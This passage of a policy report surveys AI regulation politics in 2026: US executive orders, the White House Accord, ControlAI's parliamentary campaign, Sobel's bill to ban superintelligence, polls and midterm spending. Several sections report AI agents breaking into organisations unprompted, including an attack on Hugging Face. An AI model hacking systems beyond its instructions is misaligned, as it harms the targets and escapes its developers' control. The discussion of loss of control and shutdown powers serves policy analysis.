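The June draft would also override, for three years, state laws aimed specifically at AI development. Many Republicans had already opposed such pre-emption in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 for Blackburn's amendment removing a moratorium on state AI regulation from Trump's tax and spending bill. But her own early outline would override state laws on managing catastrophic risk, so even she accepts some pre-emption if federal rules replace the state laws.

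After the summer's break-ins, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending oversight bills, ExecutiveGov reports. Another Republican, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, drafted an *AI Incident Reporting Act* under which some developers would report to the Commerce Department. By early October, Congress had not passed a law broadly regulating AI, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

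### Religious and populist reasons

Blackburn, Sanders and Chip Roy, a Republican representative from Texas, appeared at the Pro-Human Assembly on 15 September 2026. Roy belongs to the House Freedom Caucus, which usually wants a smaller federal government, so he and Sanders agree on little else.

Religious conservatives often argue that people have a God-given dignity, and that building a mind to surpass or replace them is wrong in itself. Hawley made a related argument at the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025, saying that transhumanism, the ambition to transcend human limits through technology, could not coexist with American ideals. In May 2025 the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to Trump supporting powerful AI tools but opposing autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control.

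This religious objection doesn't depend on estimates of probability such as Hinton's 10% to 20%. A proof that superintelligence was safe would remove much of the case for Sanders's bill, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks that people should not create a successor to themselves. However, the objection is much less persuasive to anyone who doesn't share its premises.

Populist conservatives share Sanders's suspicion of technology billionaires, though their complaints partly differ. Blackburn's draft aims to "safeguard children, creators, communities and stop censorship", and her outline would require audits for political bias because she believes AI systems discriminate against conservatives. Sanders talks more about inequality and who should own AI. Both sides worry about children, jobs and the cost of data centres.

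They can agree on outside testing or the right to sue a developer without settling these differences. Conservatives who distrust federal agencies and remember complaints of censorship are less likely to support a cabinet department with the power to dissolve companies, as in the Sanders–Casar bill. They may prefer Hawley's programme, which gives the government a great deal of information but leaves most decisions to Congress.

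### Executive Order 14409

Trump has used the word "hoax" about the alarm over AI, and in October KUNR reported that he had largely dismissed the warnings. In its documents, his administration takes some of the dangers, especially cyberattacks, more seriously.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told security agencies to develop a classified way of measuring AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers could choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners.

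Under the order, this arrangement cannot be read to authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Even if the government examined a model and found it dangerous, the order would give it no power to delay the release. These limits are the main difference between the order and both the Sanders–Casar bill, which requires approval, and S. 2938, which at least requires participation.

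Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw the order and a national security memorandum four days later as a move towards a more "custodial" policy. This is fair compared with early 2025, when Trump was removing Biden's rules. But the order's tests cover what a model can do to computer networks, not whether its developer can control it. The legislative framework that Trump had unveiled in March also had other priorities, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists as children, communities, creators, free speech, innovation and the workforce.

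The order also told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That addresses misuse, but it is a poor fit for an agent that attacks a system without being asked to. Federal hacking law generally requires that a person intended the unauthorised access, and OpenAI's staff did not intend the attack on Hugging Face.

The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. Nolan (2026) reported in August that the government was keeping it private, and that critics feared officials were quietly deciding which companies got a head start. Trahan argued that AI oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Secrecy has a real justification, since published tests of hacking ability could help attackers, but it also leaves smaller companies and the public with no way to tell whether the tests are any good.

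### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, after more break-ins had become public, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces its main commitments. Each company is to:

1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways;
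2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and to see that problems are fixed;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the findings and make sure the company acts on them.

The first step goes further than the June order because it covers a system's alignment as well as its usefulness to a hacker. It also applies during training, before any release.

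The Accord is weak on enforcement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and none of the four steps specifies a level of danger at which training must stop. A board committee might well order a halt, but the company's rivals have not promised to wait.

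Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the signatories agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Legislators who want compulsory audits can now point out that six leading companies have accepted audits in principle.

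Trump signed another order that day, telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allows and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. Marine Corps guidance applies the new term to everything the law already calls AI, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*. This makes the debate about a ban more confusing, because even a spam filter may count as super intelligence, and a bill to ban superintelligence would seem to cover it.

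### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton is a lawyer who previously chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the other members include Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

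Trump gave the force the aims of keeping America in the lead and protecting Americans' interests. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, which makes the report due around 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) says the members will also look at how companies and agencies report AI-related hacks and other incidents, and at how the government could respond better under its existing powers. If they confine themselves to those powers, they are unlikely to recommend a licensing law.

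Most of the visible activity since October has come from other departments. The Justice Department set up its own task force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. The law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes it as the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group. The task force will coordinate cases against foreign agents, criminals and companies that misuse AI, and advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation". On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, but its existing programmes continued unchanged. These changes clarify officials' responsibilities for misuse but do little about systems that act against their developers' instructions.

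### Would slowing down help China?

Clayton's argument against slowing down is partly about safety. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He believes that falling behind would increase the dangers from America's adversaries, including ones not yet identified, and that the leading country will be better able to handle them. In September he had rejected a pause, arguing that other countries were still developing AI. Trump also argues that a slowdown could give Chinese firms an advantage.

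A rival with much stronger AI could attack American networks faster than anyone could repair them. American researchers would also have less chance to study the most capable systems, because a foreign government would control them. These are serious reasons not to stop alone indefinitely. But like Kevin O'Leary's complaint about Sanders, this argument depends on the leading country controlling what it builds, and a faster race would leave less time to learn how to do that.

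The Republican bills address the China argument mainly through their design. S. 2938 would not stop anyone from training a larger model, and it includes weaponisation by a foreign adversary among the harms to test for. Blackburn's outline would make chip companies offer advanced AI chips to American businesses before exporting them to China, and Obernolte's draft would exclude China from a proposed coalition on technical standards unless it met trade rules. In January 2025, Hawley also introduced a bill to cut American AI development off from China altogether. On this view, the United States can keep its lead by denying China technology while holding its own companies to a safety standard.

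The administration has been less strict about chip exports to China than its rhetoric suggests. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Supporters argue that such sales keep China dependent on American technology. But Republicans who want AI rules can fairly ask why a safety test would endanger the American lead more than these sales would.

A better objection to S. 2938 on China concerns theft. The energy secretary could demand a model's weights, and anyone who stole them from a government laboratory would have the finished model without paying to train it. The department has long experience of protecting nuclear secrets, but keeping a second copy would still give thieves another place to steal it from. Testers could reduce the danger by examining models on the company's own secure computers, which the bill appears to allow.

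Trump's claim of a large lead in AI weakens the case against short, compulsory tests. He told the United Nations General Assembly in September that the United States leads China "by a lot". If he was right, a compulsory 30-day review, the longest period envisaged in his own order for voluntary access, would use up little of that lead, though it could use up all of a lead of only a few weeks.

David Sacks, the investor who was Trump's first AI adviser and now co-chairs his council on science and technology, has backed the warnings from Sam Altman and Dario Amodei and accepts that companies may want to slow down. But in September he told technology leaders to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to do so. This assumes that a company can slow down alone without falling too far behind its competitors. Supporters of compulsory rules want the government to solve that problem.

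## Legislators in the United Kingdom and other countries

Before it won the 2024 general election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models. By mid-November 2026, Labour had replaced Keir Starmer with Andy Burnham as prime minister, and the United Kingdom still had no such law. More than 90 members of the Commons and Lords had signed a statement asking the government to keep its promise, and over 70 had signed a letter asking for a ban on superintelligence. ControlAI, a non-profit run by Andrea Miotti that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence worldwide, organised the statement and published the letter.

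### What members sign

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post by lgonza on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the full text of the four-sentence statement. The first sentence reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority. The second credits specialised AI with boosting growth, innovation and public services. The third makes the central claim, "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security". The fourth calls for the government to deliver the promised "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

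The statement only relays what experts have said. Members who sign it do not say how likely they think extinction is or ask for a ban. ControlAI's supporters describe the signatories as recognising extinction risk, which goes slightly beyond the text.

The number of signatories passed 100 in December 2025. The technology department responded that "AI is already regulated in the UK", according to The Epoch Times' *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. By 5 May 2026 there were 125 signatories, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. The Westminster group was split almost equally between the Lords and the Commons, where it made up roughly 7% of the 650 MPs. On 30 July, Fortune (2026) put the total at more than 125. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists several former ministers among the supporters, including Viscount Camrose (AI minister in the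 last Conservative government), Lord Browne (defence secretary) and Sir John Whittingdale (culture secretary).

ControlAI began contacting parliamentarians in late 2024, with about three staff on this work and no existing contacts in Parliament. Its staff write to politicians, brief those who agree to meet, and then ask them to sign. They had held more than 160 meetings by May, and about 48% of the politicians they briefed who had not already supported the campaign signed. Members of the public sent more than 10,000 emails, but these produced only five to ten signatures. The figures come largely from ControlAI, and lgonza, who belongs to a group that works with it, declares a conflict of interest. Politicians who accept a briefing are probably more interested than those who ignore the invitation, so the success rate would be lower across Parliament.

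Even so, the campaign grew quickly, gaining about 70 Westminster supporters a year, compared with 45 for Zero Hour, a similar campaign for a climate bill. However, ControlAI mostly reached backbenchers, who hold no government post. According to lgonza, between late 2024 and the end of 2025 ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with companies and other industry supporters, and about one with ControlAI.

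### What peers asked and ministers answered

On 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, asked ministers to acknowledge publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, to prevent its development in Britain, and to champion an international ban. He quoted Dario Amodei as putting the chance of AI "destroying humanity" at 10% to 25%, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes the official record. That misstated Amodei's estimate, which was not limited to extinction.

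Lord Leong, answering for the government, accepted none of the three requests. He said that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, had examined more than 30 of them. He also said that most AI should be regulated where people use it, and he personally thought it would be very difficult to have one AI bill "to cover everything". That objection is reasonable for a comprehensive law, but in its statement ControlAI asks for a narrow one covering only the most powerful systems.

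Three weeks later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked whether the government would propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. He pointed out that countries had agreed in difficult times to ban chemical weapons and reduce nuclear ones. He also cited the Warnock committee, which in the 1980s proposed a 14-day limit on research on human embryos when scientists could keep them alive for only about two days. This example shows that a country can set a limit before the technology reaches it. It is less useful as a guide to enforcement, because a foreign laboratory that ignored the 14-day rule posed no danger to people in Britain.

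Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, offered the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as a precedent and claimed that every country had signed it within two years, but universal ratification took until 2009. He argued more convincingly against the government's preference for regulating AI where people use it, saying that nobody can regulate the use of something they no longer control. The break-in at Hugging Face that summer supported this argument, since no customer was involved.

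Several peers who took the danger seriously still opposed a moratorium or doubted that it could happen, as Parallel Parliament records:

- Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because Donald Trump would probably obstruct it.
- Lord Tarassenko, an independent crossbencher, considered it unenforceable. He wanted ministers to consult on giving the AI Security Institute legal powers to make companies submit their models for testing.
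- Lord Markham, a Conservative, said North Korea had obtained nuclear weapons even though they require large, visible facilities, and that superintelligence would be easier to hide.

Markham's comparison is weaker for today's largest training runs, which need enormous data centres, but it will become stronger as compute requirements fall. However, he mainly objected to a "one-sided moratorium", whereas Hunt had asked for an international one.

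Baroness Lloyd, the minister, described the institute's research on systems that might evade human control, but said she could not speculate about legislation. She did not say whether the government would propose a moratorium. On 3 February Baroness Berger, who leads ControlAI's campaign in the Lords, asked when superintelligence would arrive. According to Parallel Parliament, Leong told her that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. Westminster Brief's *AI Superintelligence* (2026) records a minister's assurance in the same exchange that the government would "legislate where necessary".

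These debates do not reliably show how widespread such worries are in Parliament. Fairfax, Hunt and others thanked ControlAI for its help, and many speakers used the same quotations. In the January debate, Baroness Cass said she could drop some of her quotations because colleagues had already read them out.

### From regulation to a ban

On 18 March 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tabled an amendment to the government's cyber security bill, with the support of 11 MPs from three parties. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened severe harm to human life, critical infrastructure or national security, and would require a report on the causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. The government later rejected the idea of a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon,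 While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

On 8 September, five days after Bernie Sanders announced his American bill, Sobel introduced a separate bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI drafted Sobel's bill. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition, which covers an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities responsible. The bill would also monitor and restrict precursors, the resources and inputs that could contribute to such a system, and commit the government to seeking an international prohibition.

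Unlike the definition in Sanders's bill, Sobel's depends only on danger, so it avoids arguments over which human abilities to count. But it could cover systems far short of superintelligence. An AI tool that hackers used to disable a government department might meet the definition even if it were better than people only at breaking into computers. Courts would have to decide how much damage is "serious".

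On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to pursue an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

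The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that bills from individual members very rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time.

According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, former Labour minister Darren Jones wrote to Burnham and the heads of the United Nations and the OECD, calling instead for a treaty on the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence", and said he did not want to ban innovation. Miotti, however, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that merely slowing down would do nothing about the threat.

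### The committees and the missing bill

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called on 14 September for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. It based its case on the "scale and seriousness of threats posed to human rights", as quoted in the first Mondaq article. Its inquiry, described in UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, examined how to safeguard those rights when people develop and use AI. The committee had heard from Roman Yampolskiy, who defends a ban on superintelligence, at a session recorded in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), but its call for a bill doesn't depend on his argument.

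The case for a single regulator is partly administrative. At least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI, but none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). According to Parallel Parliament, the Conservative Lord Harper opposed a single regulator in a debate on 4 June. He wanted existing regulators to apply common principles and balance them against their duties to support growth and innovation.

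The committee and ControlAI both want legislation, but their aims require different laws. Evidence published by the UK Parliament includes a complaint that the promised frontier bill would cover "tomorrow's models, not today's", and so do little about systems such as ChatGPT. A bill that narrow might satisfy ControlAI's signatories but disappoint people worried about discrimination or surveillance.

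Ministers have delivered neither. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a minister, asked about AI legislation on 16 July 2026, pointed to a bill on regulation for growth. The government's AI update of 7 September listed no frontier AI bill. A month later, Breese (2026) found in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

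Without a law, the government depends on companies' cooperation. The AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, but the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. When the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about this in September, the prime minister agreed that AI posed "risks to our national security" and said it could also make the country safer.

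The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, is closer to ControlAI's concerns than the human rights report is. It lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including that the government has no legal right to examine models, no power to stop a deployment, and inadequate controls on training and on companies' internal use of unreleased systems. The committee includes loss of control among the risks that may outpace the government's ability to manage them.

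On 30 November Burnham told senior MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which systems could improve themselves without human direction. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he said that humans must always keep control, promised to chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and proposed international guardrails. His language was much stronger than in his September answer, though he spoke of significant harm and did not mention extinction. He also asked companies to be transparent and to work with the institute, but did not announce a law requiring this.

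### Canada and Germany

ControlAI has taken its campaign to other legislatures, including Canada's, where one staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. lgonza credits this work with several hearings on the risks of superintelligence by May 2026. The Canadian version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* names extinction risk and goes further than the British one by calling on Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime prohibiting superintelligence. Its supporters include the Liberal MP Judy Sgro, two senators, and Martin Champoux, who signed on behalf of all the Bloc Québécois MPs. A whole party group's endorsement is a stronger commitment than scattered signatures, but the Bloc is in opposition and cannot make government policy.

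The campaign in Germany is at an earlier stage. ControlAI's German page listed one supporter, the Bundestag member Matthias David Mieves, and its text still called on Canada to negotiate the agreement.

### What a signature is worth

Members risk little by signing. Labour MPs who sign the British statement are asking their own government to keep a promise they were elected on, and signing does not commit them to a particular bill. Support also appears to shrink as the request becomes more demanding. The statement had 93 signatories at Westminster, while the letter supporting a ban had just over 70 and the shutdown amendment had 11 co-sponsors. The comparison is rough, because the campaigners had more time to collect names for the statement and only MPs could sponsor the amendment.

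A vote against one's own party is better evidence of conviction than a signature. In 2011, 87 MPs backed the People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on membership of the European Union, and that October 81 Conservatives voted for a referendum against their party's instructions. To show that their signatures reflect as much conviction, ControlAI's supporters would have to rebel on an AI vote more often than similar colleagues who had not signed.

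Evidence of influence on the government would have to come from the government's own decisions. Friends of the Earth launched its campaign for a climate law in May 2005, and the bill was in the government's programme 18 months later. ControlAI has campaigned for longer than that without getting a frontier AI bill, though it started with a much less familiar issue. Ministers' answers hardly changed between December 2025 and July 2026, while the number of signatories rose from 100 to 125. Burnham's language did change that autumn, but by then AI agents had broken into several organisations, and he attributed his concern to the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies.

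The campaign did make sure that Sobel had a finished bill to introduce when the break-ins made the subject urgent. ControlAI would have a much better claim to have changed policy if a future government bill adopted the controls on precursors in Sobel's bill, or if official papers showed that pressure from signatories had changed ministers' position.

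## Polls, elections and the 2026 midterms

Dozens of polls and the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 have given American voters more chances than most to show whether they share the worry of politicians who signed statements about extinction. Large majorities want AI developed more slowly and regulated more. It is much less clear how many of them would choose a candidate for that reason, or how many are thinking of extinction when they ask for caution.

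### How many people expect extinction

In 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, or 46% in all. The question came after two others, on whether AI would overtake human intelligence and on a possible pause, which may have made people more worried. In March 2025 the figure was 37%, according to a Future of Life Institute summary of related polls.

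Other pollsters get very different numbers because they ask different questions. The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of them said AI was likely to cause human extinction. On 13–15 September, Politico's pollster, the London firm Public First, asked 2,064 adults to rate the risk on a scale. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. A politician could therefore cite the same poll to claim that 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk of extinction or that only 17% expect it.

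Some of these opinions are loosely held. When YouGov polled 1,770 adults for Yahoo in October 2025, most thought AI would one day destroy humanity, but 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, according to Android Central (2025). At least a tenth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. Many respondents had probably not thought about either one before, although both could come true, since a system doesn't have to be smarter than people to do enormous damage.

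### Slowing, stopping and China

Most adults polled want more regulation of AI. In a YouGov survey of 1,099 adults between 31 March and 2 April 2026, 48% said AI should be regulated "much more" and 27% said "somewhat more", while 4% wanted less regulation (YouGov, *AI*, 2026).

Results vary more when polls ask about a pause or a ban. In September 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, and 63% of voters said regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*. In an October 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a prohibition, found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. When Politico's pollster asked people to choose between pausing to reduce the risks and continuing for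 the sake of the benefits, 48% chose to pause and 31% chose to continue. Support for a pause probably depends on whether the question mentions what people might give up.

Public First put the same choice to people in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Support for a pause ranged from 45.1% to 50.8% across these five countries and the United States, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), so American opinion is not unusual.

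Americans favour slowing AI development more than stopping it. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing. A CBS/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, taken on 16–18 September, found that very few wanted to stop AI completely. These views are closer to support for pacing AI development than for the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill.

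Poll answers about competing with China can look contradictory. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. In an earlier Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, from December 2025, eight in ten favored a careful approach and two in ten favored rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Yet most people in the CBS survey thought the United States must develop AI faster than China (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

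The most likely explanation is that CBS let respondents want both things, while Reuters and Fox made them choose. Almost half of 2024 Trump voters chose the other way, telling Politico's pollster that America should not yield to other countries on AI even if keeping its lead meant taking risks.

None of these questions mentions an agreement under which China would slow down too, so the answers are poor evidence of whether the public would support a treaty. They also don't show that the public would accept an American pause while China carried on.

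### Before and after the break-ins of July

If the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed the public, the share of people who think AI is developing too fast should have jumped afterwards. Fox News asked about this in late January 2026 (cited in FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home*), the Pew Research Center in February (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026)), YouGov in May (YouGov (2026)), and the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in September (reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)).

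| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | Late January | 59% | 33% | 6% |
| Pew | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | Not reported | 2% |
| AP-NORC | September | 64% | 27% | 8% |

Pew's February poll let people say they were unsure, and 16% did. Among those with an opinion, 75% already thought AI was advancing too quickly, a larger share than in September, so there was no jump. Most Americans seem to have held this view before any AI agent had broken into anything.

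The share of people who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, its highest since the series began in March. If both samples were about the same size, chance alone could produce a change of nearly four points. In early March, NBC News found that 57% of 1,000 registered voters thought the costs of AI outweighed the benefits, according to The Washington Times (2026). In NBC's November exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. The apparent rise between the two NBC polls may reflect differences in the questions and in who answered them.

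The gap between the parties widened. At the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. In the September AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and only about half of Republicans said so. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows the same pattern over a longer period. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%.

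The timing suggests that people were taking cues from politicians, since Sanders proposed his ban that month and Trump argued against slowing down. A campaign that had drawn worried people from both parties may have more trouble recruiting Republican legislators if their voters come to see the issue as Democratic.

### Support without priority

A question such as "should AI be more regulated?" measures support, and people can say yes without giving anything up. Salience is how much an issue matters to someone compared with other issues, and pollsters measure it by making them choose between issues.

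In The Argument's poll, 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain reports that 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. Since 27% thought extinction likely overall, only about 2% of voters both expected it and prioritised AI. Roughly two-thirds of those who prioritised AI therefore had some other reason, such as jobs.

Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, reached a similar result by showing people sets of issues and asking, "Which of these issues do you believe is the most important facing America today?" In January 2026 it polled 8,559 people, and AI ranked 29th of 39 issues (Blue Rose Research, 2026). In March, AI ranked 30th of 40 in the firm's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), produced for the climate coalition America Is All In. But AI was gaining importance faster than any other issue the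 firm tracked.

All those figures date from before July. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. This is not directly comparable with the earlier 6% for salience, because a voter can call any number of things a major factor, and the question combined AI with data centres, so someone angry about an electricity bill would also say yes. Days before the election, HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) still found that voters did not rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes.

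Jain expects AI's importance to voters to rise suddenly if they begin to feel its effects themselves. He compares it with abortion, where ending the constitutional right had long been unpopular but seriously hurt Republicans in elections only once it happened. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that it would take a crisis to make voters care. That would be a problem for extinction risk, because a crisis large enough to convince everyone might come too late to prevent the next one.

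### What the AI money bought

Two networks of political committees spent heavily in the midterms to influence AI policy. Both are centred on super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on an election if they do not coordinate with the candidates. Leading the Future wants light national rules. Its funders include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which is not the London polling firm, wants stricter oversight. It had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Meta planned to spend a further $65 million on state-level contests.

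Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won, with two races still uncalled. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won, as NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports. Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence that voters preferred its side, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. It lost most of its competitive races, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Its worst defeat was in South Carolina, where it spent more than $4.1 million on Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost a heavily Republican state.

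Leading the Future's best-known success came earlier, in June, when Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat after the group spent $8 million against him. Public First had spent $15 million to support him, so money alone can't explain the result. The victory also cost Leading the Future donations. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation, and another major donor, Ron Conway, later said he would not give again.

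Even a clear win for either side would have been an unreliable measure of opinion on AI. Leading the Future copied the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 strategy of running advertisements about whatever voters already care about. Its advertisements could focus on immigration or the economy and not mention AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

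The contest between the two networks was not a vote on banning superintelligence. Public First supports regulation, and the chief executive of its largest donor opposes a pause, so its gains matter mainly for the less drastic bills. Two of the candidates it backed who won House seats, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, had written state AI laws.

Leading the Future can still use whatever access it bought to block legislation, which is easier than passing it. But the politicians it supported may not cooperate. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its largest beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said AI "could also destroy our kids".

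### Data centres on the ballot

Voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres on 3 November and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than a thousand people. Other trackers agree on the result but give different totals. Engadget reported 45 measures, and Ballotpedia counted at least 50 over the whole year, according to Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026).

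About half of the measures were in Ohio, where Urbana and Hubbard banned data centres with 76% and 77% of the vote. Many measures elsewhere were milder, such as a cap on facilities above 25 megawatts, a 180-day delay, or a requirement to ask voters before approving a project.

There are good reasons not to count these votes as support for the cause of people who fear extinction from AI, although those people might welcome the results because frontier AI needs data centres.

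Most of the complaints were local. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) cites Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter who knocked on doors in northern Florida, as saying that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) quotes Keith Durkin, a professor whose university polled Ohio, on worries about rising bills and a vulnerable grid. In a poll that FiftyPlusOne describes, nearly a third of those who supported a local data centre changed their minds if it would add $5 a month to household bills, and at $50 only a third still supported it. Such sensitivity to a $5 increase suggests that these respondents were not weighing the risk of human extinction.

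A local data center ban would also be poorly suited to preventing extinction. Noise and water use are local problems, so a town avoids them if the developer builds elsewhere, but an AI system that escapes control is just as dangerous if it was trained in the next county.

Few people voted on these measures, and those who did were not typical of the country. In *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, Slade, Stockton and colleagues count 265,967 votes on local moratoriums, of which about 205,000 (77%) were for restrictions. Each of the previous two midterms drew more than 100 million voters. Campaigners had themselves gathered support for many of the measures, in places where opposition was already strong.

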